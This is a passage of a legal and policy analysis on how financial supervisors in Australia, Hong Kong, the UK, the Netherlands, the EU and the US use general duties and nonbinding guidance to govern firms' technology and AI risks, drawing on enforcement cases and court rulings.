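The Australian cases involved hackers, not models, but they are relevant here because the judges considered more fully what "adequate" means and who decides it.

RI Advice licensed about 100 independently owned financial advice practices, which had served at least 60,000 clients since May 2018. The practices suffered nine cyber incidents between 2014 and 2020. In the worst incident, an intruder had access to one practice's server for several months, potentially exposing the personal information of several thousand people. About 90 percent of that practice's desktop computers lacked up-to-date antivirus software, and the server held passwords in text files. RI Advice had written security standards for its practices, but until May 2018 it did little to enforce them beyond asking advisers to confirm that they had read them.

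ASIC sued RI Advice in August 2020 and initially sought a penalty, but the parties settled shortly before the trial. In May 2022 the Federal Court declared that the firm had breached its duties to provide services efficiently and fairly and to have adequate risk management systems. RI Advice paid no penalty but had to hire a cybersecurity expert and contribute A$750,000 to ASIC's costs.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd*, RI Advice objected that nobody had identified a norm requiring any particular system for managing cyber risk. Justice Rofe (2022) did not have to resolve this, because ASIC's case did not depend on such a norm. The parties agreed that the statutory duty is itself the source of the obligation, so a firm can breach it without breaking any other rule. Rofe held that in a technical field, the court should judge adequacy by what a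 reasonable person qualified in that field would do, not by what the general public expects. The court would probably use expert witnesses to establish what such a person would do.

A court judging an AI model's controls would hear from experts, who would probably draw on published frameworks to explain what competent firms do. A guideline could therefore shape the outcome even if the judge never cited it. RI Advice's own guidance seems to have had a similar effect. The admitted breach ended on 5 August 2021, and by the next day most of the practices had adopted most of the 11 best practices in the firm's cybersecurity guide.

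On 9 February 2026 the Federal Court ordered FIIG Securities, a bond dealer that held roughly A$3 billion to A$3.7 billion of client assets, to pay a A$2.5 million penalty and A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs. It also ordered FIIG to carry out a compliance programme under an independent expert. Hackers had taken about 385 gigabytes of data from the firm in an attack that began on 19 May 2023. FIIG notified some 18,000 clients, according to ASIC (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Australia landmark penalty for cyber security failures* (2026) describes the A$2.5 million penalty as the court's first civil penalty for cybersecurity failures under the general licence duties.

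FIIG and ASIC agreed that FIIG should have installed critical software updates within 30 days, required passwords of at least 14 characters on its most powerful accounts, reviewed access rights every quarter and tested its defences against simulated attacks every year. Section 912A contains none of these numbers, and Justice Derrington (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, did not name any published standard as their source. The judge accepted the parties' account and tied it to FIIG's size, the data it held and the assets it looked after. That account does not bind other firms, but a compliance officer at a similar dealer would be unwise to ignore it. A settlement can therefore create an obligation in practice, much as a guideline does.

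The court's declaration on risk management rested entirely on FIIG's failure to carry out controls it had already adopted in its own policies. An Australian broker that wrote a voluntary AI framework into its risk management system would therefore run the same risk as a US bank that adopts one as internal policy.

The penalty was a fifth of FIIG's net assets, but it may not deter every firm. Compliance would have cost FIIG about A$1.2 million over the whole period, while the penalty, ASIC's costs and FIIG's spending after the attack came to about A$4.5 million. A firm that considered only these sums would expect to save money by neglecting its security if it thought the chance of such an outcome was below about 27 percent. Counting lost customers as well would lower that threshold.

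### Hong Kong's circular on language models

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has linked generative AI to existing duties much more explicitly. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, told fund managers in June 2023 that they would be responsible for any problems arising from their use of generative AI, according to KPMG's *Hong Kong regulator reminds industry to ensure generative AI is used responsibly* (2023). On 12 November 2024 the SFC issued a circular on language models. It took effect immediately and was intended to guide firms on how to comply with their existing obligations, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024).

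The circular's four core principles cover senior management, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and outside suppliers. It also applies to firms that buy a product built on a language model, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*. Freshfields notes that managers must stay involved throughout a system's life and ensure that qualified people oversee its development or purchase.

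The SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses of AI. It expects a person to check the model's output for these uses for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. It also expects firms to test whether the model's answers remain sound when users word their questions differently, and to tell clients they are dealing with AI.

The SFC links these expectations to its Code of Conduct, which requires firms to act with skill, care and diligence and to have the resources and procedures their business needs. A firm is not liable in court for breaching the Code alone, but under Hong Kong's securities statute, courts must take its relevant provisions into account. The SFC must also consider the Code before deciding that a firm's conduct was harmful enough to investors to count as misconduct. The circular therefore explains what the Code requires, and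 a breach of the Code can help to establish a breach of the statute.

If a Hong Kong broker lets a language model write share recommendations, one may contain a fabricated profit figure that nobody checks before clients buy the shares. The SFC could then argue that the broker had failed to act with care and diligence under the Code, and use the circular to show that a careful firm would have had someone check the figure. It would have no reason to accuse the broker of breaching the circular itself. For misconduct, the SFC can suspend or revoke a licence, or fine a firm up to HK$10 million or three times the profit it made, whichever is greater.

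The notification requirements under the SFC's licensing rules are one part of the arrangement that is binding in its own right. They apply to firms that use language models for high-risk purposes, and the notifications also help the SFC identify which firms to ask about their models. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes a June 2026 circular on such attacks in which the SFC reminded firms of these requirements. The SFC also warned in the circular that it might review firms' preparedness or take supervisory action, according to Timothy Loh's *Circular to licensed corporations, SFC-licensed virtual asset service providers and associated entities*.

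Lawyers advised clients to take the 2024 circular seriously. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) refers to "new requirements", which overstates the circular's legal force, much as Linklaters overstated that of Singapore's draft guidelines.

### Punishment after the loss

Critics object that this kind of enforcement gives firms little warning. Many licensees "were caught by surprise" when ASIC sued RI Advice, according to Sparke Helmore's *AFS licensees on notice*, partly because the hackers had attacked the advice practices and not the licensee itself. Later firms could learn from that case, but about three-quarters of FIIG's period of breach came before the judgment.

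But these firms are not very sympathetic examples. FIIG went almost four years without installing the update for EternalBlue, a software flaw that became notorious worldwide in 2017. Two Sigma's staff had reported the weakness at their firm, and AXA Rosenberg's managers hid the one at theirs. The objection would be much stronger for a firm that used an AI agent carefully when experts disagreed about how to test one. With hindsight, a supervisor could easily identify the test that would have caught the error. Derrington acknowledged a similar danger with hacking, observing that a successful attack does not by itself show that a firm's security was inadequate.

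The supervisors also acted late, in each case after clients had lost money or hackers had reached their data. The duties allowed earlier action. The SEC can enforce the compliance rule before any loss, and FIIG's breach of its duties began four years before the attack. But a supervisor rarely learns about a badly tested model until it fails, unless examiners ask. AXA Rosenberg disclosed its error only when an inspection was about to start, which suggests that examinations can reveal problems earlier than enforcement does.

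One advantage of general duties is that supervisors can apply them to technology that nobody foresaw when the law was written. The SEC's compliance rule was more than 15 years old when Two Sigma's staff found the weakness, and it needed no amendment. General duties also avoid the problem of definition in the SEC's withdrawn proposal. Hong Kong's approach answers part of the complaint about notice, because the SFC told firms what it expected from language models before it had to discipline anyone for a particular failure. Firms still have to accept the SFC's reading of the Code or be prepared to contest it.

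None of the four firms contested its case to the end. Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg settled with the SEC, while RI Advice and FIIG agreed with ASIC that they had breached their duties before the court approved the orders. It is therefore still unclear how a judge would rule if a firm argued that its controls over a new technology had been reasonable.

Such a ruling may not come soon in the United States. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said he prefers formal rulemaking to "regulation-by-enforcement", especially for crypto assets, according to *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Minor (2025), in *SEC Focused On Fraud As Actions Markedly Declined In 2025*, counted 313 stand-alone enforcement actions in the year to September 2025. SEC enforcement activity fell that year to its lowest level in a decade, and the agency had lost about a fifth of its staff. An adviser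 that neglects a known weakness in its AI is probably less likely to face a case like Two Sigma's than it was in January 2025, even though its legal duties have not changed.

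## Personal duties of senior managers and duties to customers in the United Kingdom

British supervisors can fine a senior manager who was responsible for the part of a firm that broke the rules and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager hid nothing. By contrast, Two Sigma and FIIG paid their penalties as companies, and the SEC penalised Barr Rosenberg personally because he had told staff to keep an error quiet. British firms also have a general duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which covers an AI system's recommendations to them and the prices it sets for them.

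### Why Britain has no AI rules for finance

Two authorities supervise Britain's large financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Neither has written a rulebook for AI. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech quoted by the accountancy firm PwC that existing frameworks, such as the ones for senior managers and consumers, gave the FCA "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI".

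Like the general duties in the United States and Australia, these frameworks need no definition of AI and already cover new kinds of model. Since 2023 both authorities have had a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness, which gives them another reason to avoid rules that foreign rivals of UK firms might not face. However, each firm has to work out what the duties mean for its own systems. The FCA's 2024 AI Update explained how its existing rules apply to AI, but firms continued to ask for more practical guidance.

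### A named person for each responsibility

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) traces the regime's detailed statutory requirements to the period after the financial crisis, when confidence in financial regulation was low. A firm must assign certain responsibilities to named senior managers. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, so a supervisor investigating a failure can look up who was in charge.

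Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. A supervisor can fine a manager who breaks the rule, publicly censure them or ban them from senior posts in the industry. FCA rules prohibit a firm from paying an employee's fine.

Firms do not have to make a senior manager responsible for AI as such. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the responsibility often falls to whoever holds the chief operations function, and that the regulators see no need for a new role. This works well enough for a helpdesk bot, but it is less clear who is responsible for a lending model that the technology department maintains, the risk department approves and the retail bank uses to make decisions. *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the lack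 of a clearly identified senior manager for AI among the main enforcement risks.

The supervisor must prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. Parliament legislated in 2013 to make senior bankers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government abandoned the plan before the regime began. A manager who has kept no records will still struggle to answer the supervisor's case.

The government is now scaling back the regime. In 2025 it consulted on letting the regulators approve fewer managers in advance and on moving the rules for less senior staff out of legislation. It intends to keep individual accountability, so these changes should make little difference to a manager whose AI system goes wrong.

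### Why managers have more reason to follow guidelines

A bank's operations chief might have to decide whether to commission an outside test of an AI agent that serves customers. If the test costs £300,000 and the bank expects it to prevent £200,000 of losses, the bank has no financial reason to order it. But if a guideline recommends independent testing, the operations chief has a good reason to order it anyway, because the bank pays for the test, while she would have to pay any fine herself and might never hold a senior post again.

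Although the guideline creates no obligation for the bank, it can matter a great deal to the senior manager who runs the bank's systems, because it gives her something to measure her decisions against. Nobody can say with much confidence what counts as reasonable steps for a technology that is two years old. If she compares the bank's controls with a published list of good practices, asks about the gaps and records what she did, she has evidence to show a supervisor after a failure. She can depart from the list, but should write down why.

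Under this incentive, a manager who mainly wants to protect herself may also collect signed assurances without finding out whether the model works. She may reject a useful system because nobody will blame her for a tool the bank never bought. Industry complained in evidence to Parliament that unclear regulation was having a "chilling effect on high-end AI adoption", according to the technology news site The Stack.

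### The TSB migration

The best precedent on technology involved an ordinary computer system at TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB rented its IT from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. After Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid to take it over in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would design, build and operate the platform with help from their own suppliers.

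TSB moved its data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking broke down, and all 550 branches had problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

In December 2022 the two supervisors fined the bank £48.65 million, with the PRA imposing £18.9 million and the FCA £29.75 million. The PRA's fine would have been £27 million if TSB had not settled. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains that TSB had breached Fundamental Rule 2, which requires a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence. The bank had relied too heavily on SABIS and had not overseen it closely enough for a project of that size.

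The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 on 13 April 2023, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. He had breached Conduct Rule 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with the PRA's rules on outsourcing. He and another senior manager split responsibility for those rules.

Much of the case concerned a letter of 5 April 2018, in which SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter also referred to confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which SABIS had not yet received. The PRA found that parts of these assurances were statements of good intention or expectation, and that the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats. In the memo recommending that the move go ahead, Abarca wrote a single paragraph stating that he was satisfied TSB could rely on the letter. He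 did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations, nor had he made TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with the few services that had already gone live.

Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB had always believed they would not go ahead until they were ready. But the PRA judged him on the steps he took, and concluded that they "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. That standard leaves managers some room to make different decisions, but not to pass on a supplier's assurance without testing it.

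A manager who puts a frontier model in front of customers because the developer has called it safe would be taking a similar risk. She might have a better excuse than Abarca, since SABIS belonged to TSB's parent and a developer may refuse requests that a sister company would have to accept. But the supervisor might reply that a bank should not depend on a supplier it can't check. The TSB case does not settle this, partly because Abarca did not contest it through to a decision. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the PRA's findings were about assurances he personally gave, which leaves open how far a manager is liable for subordinates' mistakes.

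### The PRA's model risk principles

The PRA addresses models more directly in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. It is a supervisory statement, the type of document in which the PRA publishes its expectations. Its five principles cover identifying models and classifying their risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The PRA wants banks to treat model risk as a risk in its own right.

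SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's approval to calculate their capital requirements for credit, market or counterparty risk with their own internal models. Other firms use a standard formula. The PRA had consulted on a wider scope but narrowed it in its policy statement *PS6/23* (2023). A small bank that runs its whole lending business on an AI model can therefore be outside SS1/23, although it still has its general duties.

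For a firm within scope, the principles extend well beyond capital models to other models that inform important business decisions, including models it buys. They also call for a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management. If nobody validates a lending model, the PRA knows which manager to ask, and that manager will need to explain why. The PRA can also put pressure on the firm through its approval to use capital models, because losing that approval could raise the firm's capital requirement. US agencies, by contrast, have ruled out criticism of firms for not complying with their model guidance.

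### The Consumer Duty

The FCA's Consumer Duty came into force in July 2023 for products on sale, and a year later for older ones. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA specifies four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the firm must do | How an AI system might fall short |
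|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Design products for the needs of a defined group of customers | A model sells a product to people outside that group |
| Price and value | Charge a price that is reasonable for the benefits | A model raises prices for people who rarely compare offers |
| Consumer understanding | Give customers information they can use to decide | A chatbot leaves out a fee or misstates a risk |
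| Consumer support | Help customers use the product, complain or leave | A bot keeps a bereaved customer from reaching a person |

The Duty is an ordinary binding rule, but it is broadly worded and does not mention AI. It requires what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm, so a single bad answer from a chatbot is not necessarily a breach.

A widow with £40,000 from a life insurance policy and a £9,000 credit card debt at 24 percent interest might ask an investment firm's AI adviser what to do with the money. Clearing the debt would save her about £2,160 a year in interest, but the adviser recommends putting all £40,000 into a share fund. The £9,000 would have to earn 24 percent a year in the fund to do as well. The harm is easy to foresee, and the advice works against her financial objectives. It probably also breaches the FCA's older rules on suitable advice. The FCA would have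 to show only that a prudent firm would have prevented the recommendation, perhaps by testing the adviser on invented customers with high-interest debts. It would not have to show how the model reached the recommendation.

A firm can breach the Duty even when its pricing model works as designed. For example, a lender's model might predict that two applicants are equally likely to repay £6,000 over three years, but set a rate of 9 percent for one and 14 percent for the other because people who behave online like the second applicant seldom look elsewhere. The second borrower would pay roughly £500 more for the same loan. The Duty does not require a lender to charge everyone the same, so the lender could try to show that 14 percent was still fair value. That would be harder if it charged the higher rate mostly to older or vulnerable customers. According to WilmerHale's summary of the FCA's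 position, discriminatory results can be a breach whatever the firm intended, and a lack of explainability is no excuse.

Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. A lender that never compares the rates its model sets for different groups may therefore be in breach before anyone proves that a customer overpaid. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* advises firms to define good outcomes and foreseeable harm for each use of AI, including harm from the technology itself. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty alone, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Enforcing the Duty is mostly up to the FCA.

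### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in February 2025 and published its conclusions in its *15th Report* (2026) on 20 January 2026. *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026) reported that about 75 percent of British financial firms were using AI, with insurers and international banks furthest ahead. The committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm.

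The committee's main request of the FCA was fairly modest: comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need before they use it. David Geale, an FCA executive director, had told the committee that individuals were already "on the hook" for harm to consumers. But knowing she is liable doesn't tell a manager how much testing is enough, and firms complained of "little practical clarity". The committee also wanted AI-specific stress tests and the designation of major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers. The law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* notes that the committee could not compel any of this.

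The regulators and the Treasury replied on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, the FCA cited its extensive engagement with industry, its 2024 AI Update and its Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can experiment with AI using realistic data and extra computing power. With these examples, the FCA answered the charge of inactivity better than the complaint about clarity, since firms already had the AI Update when they told the committee they were confused. The FCA also promised further guidance, which was more useful to firms.

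Industry did not agree on how specific the guidance should be. Members of TheCityUK, which represents British financial services, wanted targeted clarification of how the two regimes apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some also warned that this clarification must not become de facto rules. Satisfying both wishes is difficult because the more precisely the FCA describes good practice, the harder it is for a manager to justify doing something else.

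### What the FCA has published since

In January 2026 the FCA also began the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, and it published the review's seven recommendations that summer. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty would stay as they were, though the firm expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA would also review its perimeter, the boundary of the activities that need its permission. Freshfields reports that the review considered the existing framework a strong foundation but expected it to face growing pressure as AI starts to act for firms and customers. If an AI agent moves a customer's savings overnight, the responsible manager has little time to intervene, so she would have to take most of her reasonable steps before switching it on.

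On 19 October 2026, the FCA published the guidance the committee had asked for, a collection of good practices and areas for improvement. *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples from supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes. It focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins note in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026), which is much the same mistake Abarca made with SABIS.

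Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argued that the findings shed little light on what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had predicted in June that the examples, though not binding, would influence supervisors' questions and become a reference point for boards and compliance teams. Both reactions are plausible, since even an unclear guideline can worry a manager who may have to explain herself later. The FCA has promised not to act against firms that follow its guidance, but it is uncertain whether this protects a firm that copies one of these examples.

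In September the FCA published observations on frontier AI and cyber resilience, which it said created no new expectations. Regulation Tomorrow reported that they still raised questions for managers, including who is responsible for decisions about using frontier AI and whether specialists review the results. On 24 November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Regulatory obligations for AI agents remain with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A technology company whose activities need no FCA permission is not subject to the senior managers regime or the Consumer Duty.

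Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Detecting a failing does not establish that a firm broke the law, and lawyers who advise on investigations have some incentive to predict them.

Neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have publicly sanctioned a senior manager over AI by early December 2026. However, investigations into senior managers are usually confidential, and public sanctions can come years after a failure. Macfarlanes cites FCA figures of 47 such investigations open in April 2022. The PRA fined Abarca about five years after TSB's systems failed, so a similar case about an AI failure in late 2026 might not become public until late 2031.

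## What courts allow supervisors to do with guidance

A firm that thinks its supervisor has read too much into a general duty can, in principle, ask a court to decide. Legislatures usually let an agency create new obligations only by a set procedure. In Britain, for example, the financial regulator has to publish a draft rule with a cost-benefit analysis and consider comments. A supervisor that punishes a firm only for departing from a guideline has in effect made a rule without following the procedure. Courts in England, the Netherlands, the European Union and the United States have each ruled on what an agency can do with guidance. None of the rulings concerned an AI guideline, though the Dutch one was about a bank's use of AI.

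### Payment protection insurance in England

British banks sold large numbers of payment protection insurance policies, which cover a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower can't work. Tens of thousands of customers complained about how the banks had sold the policies. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 89 percent of the complaints it received about these in the year to March 2009.

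In August 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, told firms how to handle the complaints. It listed common failings in past sales and linked them to its detailed sales rules and its Principles, eleven broad duties such as treating customers fairly. The British Bankers' Association sued. One of its main arguments was that the FSA had already turned the Principles into detailed rules on selling insurance, so a bank that had followed those rules owed its customers nothing more. The measures would cost the industry an estimated £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011).

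Mr Justice Ouseley dismissed the challenge in the High Court's *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). He called the Principles "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so a firm can follow every detailed rule and still breach a Principle. One disputed failing concerned single-premium policies. A customer who ended one early might get back less than a proportionate share of the premium. The detailed rules required a written summary of the policy, but the FSA now thought that a salesman might also have to explain the refund terms aloud. Ouseley accepted that this went further than the detailed rules, but held that it was lawful because it did not contradict them, for example by requiring something they prohibited. New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported that the association did not appeal.

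The same reasoning would cover a bank's chatbot that sends customers every document the rules require but mentions only a loan's advantages in conversation. The FCA could find a breach of the Consumer Duty and use its published examples of good practice to explain why, but it would still have to look at what the chatbot told customers. The FSA's Principles were binding rules, and the FSA conceded during the case that a failing on its list did not prove a breach without properly examining the circumstances of the sale. The judgment therefore does not support fining a bank merely for departing from a list.

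A guideline can also cost a firm money when a customer complains to the ombudsman. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and must take into account regulators' guidance and, where appropriate, good industry practice at the time. Ouseley held that the ombudsman could award compensation for a breach of a Principle even if the firm had followed the detailed rules. The FCA's guidance on AI might therefore help a customer misled by the chatbot get compensation, even if the FCA never took action.

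### A Dutch bank's AI

bunq, a Dutch online bank, used AI and data analysis to work out how a typical customer behaves, and assigned new retail customers this "regular user profile". The profile covered, for example, people aged 18 to 60 who made up to 150 payments a month and held no more than €10,000, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. bunq asked further questions only if a customer stopped fitting the profile.

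Dutch anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to determine the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with each customer. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), thought bunq was assuming the purpose without obtaining specific information from customers. In July 2019, DNB formally instructed bunq to change its methods.

The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, decided the case on 18 October 2022. It held that the law required a result and left the method to the bank. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* explains that a reasoned assumption about a customer could still allow bunq to assess the risk. DNB therefore had to prove that bunq's method did not achieve the required result, and it had not done so. According to Pinsent Masons' *Ruling on use of AI in banking security*, the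 tribunal also held that DNB should not make manual processes mandatory.

bunq lost where DNB could show that the required result was missing. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists failures to investigate where customers' money came from, to establish who ultimately owned some clients, and to make the stricter checks that the law requires for politically exposed people, such as senior politicians. Using AI gave bunq no defence to any of these.

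DNB later examined bunq again and fined it €2.6 million in May 2025 (*Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence*, 2025). This time it relied on four customer files in which bunq had not followed up warning signs properly. In its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), the decision rejecting bunq's objection, DNB accepted that it had to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. bunq complained that DNB had used a "black box" model to help choose which files to examine, and DNB replied that its staff had made the final selection. bunq appealed to the courts in November 2025.

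The 2022 ruling matters for AI guidelines mainly because of where it put the burden of proof. *Begrenzing van open normen in het financiële toezichtrecht* (Joosen, 2024), an article on the limits of broad duties in Dutch financial law, quotes DNB's earlier policy on its published examples, which let a firm use other methods if it could show that they were good enough. Examinations normally work this way, but in court DNB had to show that bunq's method was not good enough. If the law requires only a result, a guideline that recommends a particular method is weak evidence that a different method is inadequate.

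### European guidelines

The European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA's counterpart for banks, has issued guidelines on retail banking products. Under these guidelines, banks should design products for the needs of their target customers, test them before and during sale, and correct any problems, according to Agence Europe's *Court interprets scope of European Banking Authority's powers*. The French banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it complied with the guidelines. In November 2017 the French Banking Federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that announcement, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue such guidelines. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

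The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021) held that the European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2017 guidelines on retail banking products were not legally binding, so nobody could ask the court directly to annul them. The court could still review their validity at a national court's request, and it found that the EBA had stayed within its powers. The court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had recommended declaring the guidelines invalid, as Agence Europe's *EBA's 2017 guidelines on retail banking products should be declared invalid* reported.

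Nonbinding guidelines still have some legal effect after this ruling. The EBA pointed out that national supervisors must give reasons if they do not intend to comply, and that national courts are expected to consider the guidelines. Gentile (2021) describes EU guidance of this kind as "half law, half non-law". A commentary on the judgment, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, calls the court's reasoning "rather ambiguous".

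A bank that objects to a European guideline on AI would therefore have to challenge its national supervisor in a national court and persuade that court to refer the question. The French federation waited more than three and a half years for its answer and lost. Quelhas reports in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that it then brought a second case against EBA guidelines, which the Conseil d'État did not refer. A national supervisor that applied EIOPA's opinion on AI would probably face the same kind of slow, indirect challenge.

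### A nonbinding document that bound people

The most important American ruling concerns air pollution, but similar principles of administrative law apply to financial agencies. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on permits for factories and power stations. If a pollution standard included no periodic testing, the state issuing the permit had to add enough monitoring to yield reliable data. In 1998 two EPA officials issued 19 pages of guidance that also required states to review whether the testing already in most standards was sufficient, and to treat a one-time test as insufficient.

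Power companies and industry associations sued. The EPA argued that courts could not review the guidance because it was not binding. In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, looked instead at how the agency used the document. It held that guidance is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" if, for example, an agency bases enforcement on it or leads people to believe that it will reject permits that do not comply. The EPA had admitted that its position on the disputed point was settled, and its staff had to apply it. The court set the guidance aside because the guidance had broadened the 1992 rule, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000).

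A disclaimer therefore gives an agency little protection if its staff ignore it. If US bank examiners treated the lack of an AI inventory as a violation at every bank because a guideline recommended one, banks could make the same argument as the power companies. The banking agencies have mostly avoided this risk because their 2021 and 2026 rules restrict what examiners can do with guidance, and the OCC's AI framework is written as suggestions.

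A court will review a document only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences, but it is hard to predict which documents qualify. In an opinion on another EPA memo, the D.C. Circuit (2019) called the distinction between rules and guidance "byzantine", and the D.C. Circuit (2020) called the question of when agency action is final "seemingly labyrinthine".

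### Vague statutes after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, US courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now "exercise their independent judgment" on whether an agency has acted within its authority (quoted in UNC School of Law's *A World Turned Upside Down*, 2025).

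The change matters for banking because Congress left terms such as "unsafe or unsound practice" undefined. Under *Chevron*, a bank that disputed an agency's reading had to show that the reading was unreasonable, but now it only has to persuade the court that another reading is better. According to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' safety and soundness judgments face questions*, "unsafe or unsound practice" is particularly open to challenge because section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act only implies that agencies may define it. Section 39 expressly lets them set safety and soundness standards, and is the basis for the statutory correction plans described earlier. An agency that wanted lasting requirements on AI would therefore be safer using section 39.

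Few banks will want to challenge the narrower definition that the OCC and FDIC adopted in 2026. But if a later administration tried to widen it, perhaps to cover untested AI agents, it would have to convince a court that the statute supported the wider reading. It would have some support, because courts applied the broader Horne standard for decades. Karen Solomon, a former OCC official, told American Banker that *Loper Bright* does not overrule earlier cases decided under *Chevron*, and that courts may still give weight to an agency's view if the agency carefully explains the facts behind it. Guidance that documents how AI agents have failed at banks should therefore be more persuasive than guidance that only lists recommended controls.

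In July 2026 the Court of Federal Claims held that the Treasury had no authority to issue part of a tax regulation. ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes the case as one of the first major applications of *Loper Bright*. Older rules are also easier to challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled within days of *Loper Bright* that a new entrant to a market has six years from when it is first able to sue to challenge a regulation. A newly founded investment adviser could in principle challenge the SEC's 2003 compliance rule.

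These rulings could also push agencies away from public rules. In Law360's *Six things to know about the post-Chevron finreg impact*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge argues that *Chevron* gave regulators a reason to make policy through rulemaking, which is more public and deliberative than examination. Bloomberg Law's *Bank Regulators to Lean on Enforcement as High Court Hits Rules* similarly predicted that bank agencies would rely more on supervision "behind closed doors". The agencies' current leaders have instead limited what examiners can demand, but their successors may be more likely to make policy through supervision.

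### Why banks rarely sue

Most disagreements over guidance never reach court. As Judge notes, courts typically cannot review the confidential dealings between US banks and their examiners. A bank can appeal an examiner's finding, but it must first appeal to the supervisor. Since 1994, federal law has required each banking agency to have an appeal process independent of the examiner who made the finding. But the person who hears the appeal works for or on behalf of the same agency, which will examine the bank again next year.

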